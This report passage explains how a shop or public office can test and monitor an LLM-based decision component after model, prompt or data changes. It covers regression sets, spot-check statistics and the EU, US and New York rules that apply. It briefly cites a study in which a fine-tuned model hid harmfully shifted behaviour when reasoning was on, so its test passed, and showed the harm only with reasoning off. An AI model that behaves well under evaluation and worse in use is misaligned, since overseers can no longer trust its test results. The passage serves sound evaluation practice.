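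Changing the reasoning setting also calls for a new test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tests a fine-tuned model with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money could expose a fault that its test could not have found.

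### A changed mix of requests

A component's error rate can rise when the mix of requests changes, even if the component stays the same. The component that was five times as likely to get requests above €200 wrong made 240 errors a month when those requests were 5% of the total. If their share rises to 20% before Christmas and the total stays the same, it will make 360 errors a month.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured a similar effect. The share of answers that compression changed rose by 26–36% when they weighted their twelve tasks equally instead of by number of questions. The mix of questions also affects how many a threshold leaves for others to handle. To bring a compressed model's decisions close to the original's, software had to pass on 17–18% of the public questions but 26–30% of the researchers' own business data.

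A fixed set of test cases cannot reveal such a shift, so the shop has to count incoming cases, for example by price, product and language. If only the proportions have changed, it can recalculate its error rate from the old results with new weights. If it starts selling a new kind of product, it needs new labelled cases. If it shortens the return period from 30 days to 14, some of the old labels become wrong.

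### A small set of cases to rerun at every change

A regression set is a fixed collection of cases with checked answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building a compact one from core tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. The shop's set might have 200 cases, including ordinary requests, earlier mistakes and contrast pairs, such as a return on day 30 and one on day 31. Labelling the cases would cost €800 once, and each run would cost about €2, so the shop could also run the set every night to catch unannounced updates.

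Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest grouping test cases by risk and setting a separate pass mark for each group. If a group fell below its mark, the change would not go live until someone had reviewed it. In their small trial with 25 prompts and several Claude models, database and login code stayed stable from one model to the next, while structured output often broke. An average over all the prompts could have hidden this difference.

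One of their database functions passed every test one day and failed one test the next, with the same model. They suspect a silent update, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation could also explain the failure. Kaplan therefore recommends first comparing an unchanged model with itself. One such comparison may not be enough. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the same 4-bit version of Clef three times, two runs differed from each other on 4 of 2,400 decisions, and each differed from the third on 22.

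If an update changes 3.2% of decisions, a random sample of 200 cases will almost certainly include at least one of them. If it changes only one decision in 200, there is a 37% chance that the sample will include none, so the shop should choose some of the cases to cover rare rules. The shop then can't use the set to estimate the error rate on real requests, because the cases are no longer all random. If several decisions change, the shop should compare the old and new versions on a large random sample before it switches.

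### Monitoring when the right answer arrives late

Suppose the shop's warehouse inspects returned goods three weeks after the component approves a refund. If the error rate among 8,000 monthly approvals rises from 2% to 4%, the shop will lose about €4,400 more than usual before the first inspections reveal the problem.

Spot checks give faster but less certain warning. If staff review a random 2% of approvals, they see 160 a month and would normally find about three errors. An alarm set at seven errors would go off in about 4% of normal months, and in only 46% of months if the error rate doubled. Staff would detect problems sooner if they reviewed a larger sample in the first weeks after any change.

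The shop can track some warning signs without knowing the correct answers: the share of requests approved, the share escalated, the average confidence and the number of unreadable replies. With 2,300 requests a week, chance alone typically moves the approval rate by about 0.9 percentage points, so a jump of three points is worth investigating. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because new wrong approvals and new wrong refusals can cancel out.

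The shop should group inspection results by the date of the decision and the version of the component that made it. If it changes models on 1 December, the inspections over the next three weeks will still cover decisions made by the old one. The shop gets no inspection results for refused requests, so staff also need to review a random sample of them.

### What laws and regulators ask for

Four sets of rules show how differently regulators approach the problem.

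| Rule | Legal force | Who is responsible | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Mainly the provider of the finished system | Each system, for its intended purpose |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding since 2018 | The organisation responsible for the decision | No specific test, but limits on each use |
| US bank guidance | Not enforceable, and excludes generative AI | The bank | Each model, in proportion to its risk |
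| US medical-device guidance | Guidance not enforceable, but the duty to get devices authorised is | The manufacturer | Each planned change to a device |

The EU AI Act classifies most high-risk systems by their use. The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for essential public benefits, but not shop refunds. A public office's decisions on emergency housing would probably be covered. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes into use, against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance to suit its intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. A general benchmark score for the underlying model would not meet these requirements.

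The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. An office that builds its own component on a rented model can therefore be the provider. An organisation that uses someone else's system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign people to oversee it.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy. An unplanned change that affects compliance can require a new assessment, but it is unclear when an unannounced model update would count as such a change. Facchini also notes that the Act sets no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

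These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The delay leaves time to publish technical standards (Data Protection Report, 2026). Providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act those standards cover.

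The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts some automated decisions however accurate they are. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

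Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Refusing emergency housing almost certainly qualifies and refusing a €40 refund probably doesn't, but the article doesn't define the boundary or set a standard of accuracy. Adding a person who merely follows the model's score may not avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

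US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. In the old guidance, they asked banks to validate models for their business uses and again after material changes. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators say that generative and agentic AI models "are not within the scope of this guidance", as quoted in American Banker. Other AI models are still covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It is therefore unclear whether the guidance covers decision models that write no text but are built from generative models, as they often are.

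The guidance is also weaker than a rule. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, said that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Generative models still fall under banks' general duties to manage risk, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, and the regulators planned to seek public comment on how banks use these models.

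**The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)** has the most detailed approach to updates. The maker of an authorised medical device normally needs a new authorisation for a significant change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers of AI software can get planned changes authorised in advance. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

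This works well when the manufacturer controls the model. If it rents one, the provider may make changes that the manufacturer did not plan and does not know about.

In New York City, an employer that uses hiring software needs an independent bias audit, which is valid for up to a year. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later, and its pattern of bias had changed.
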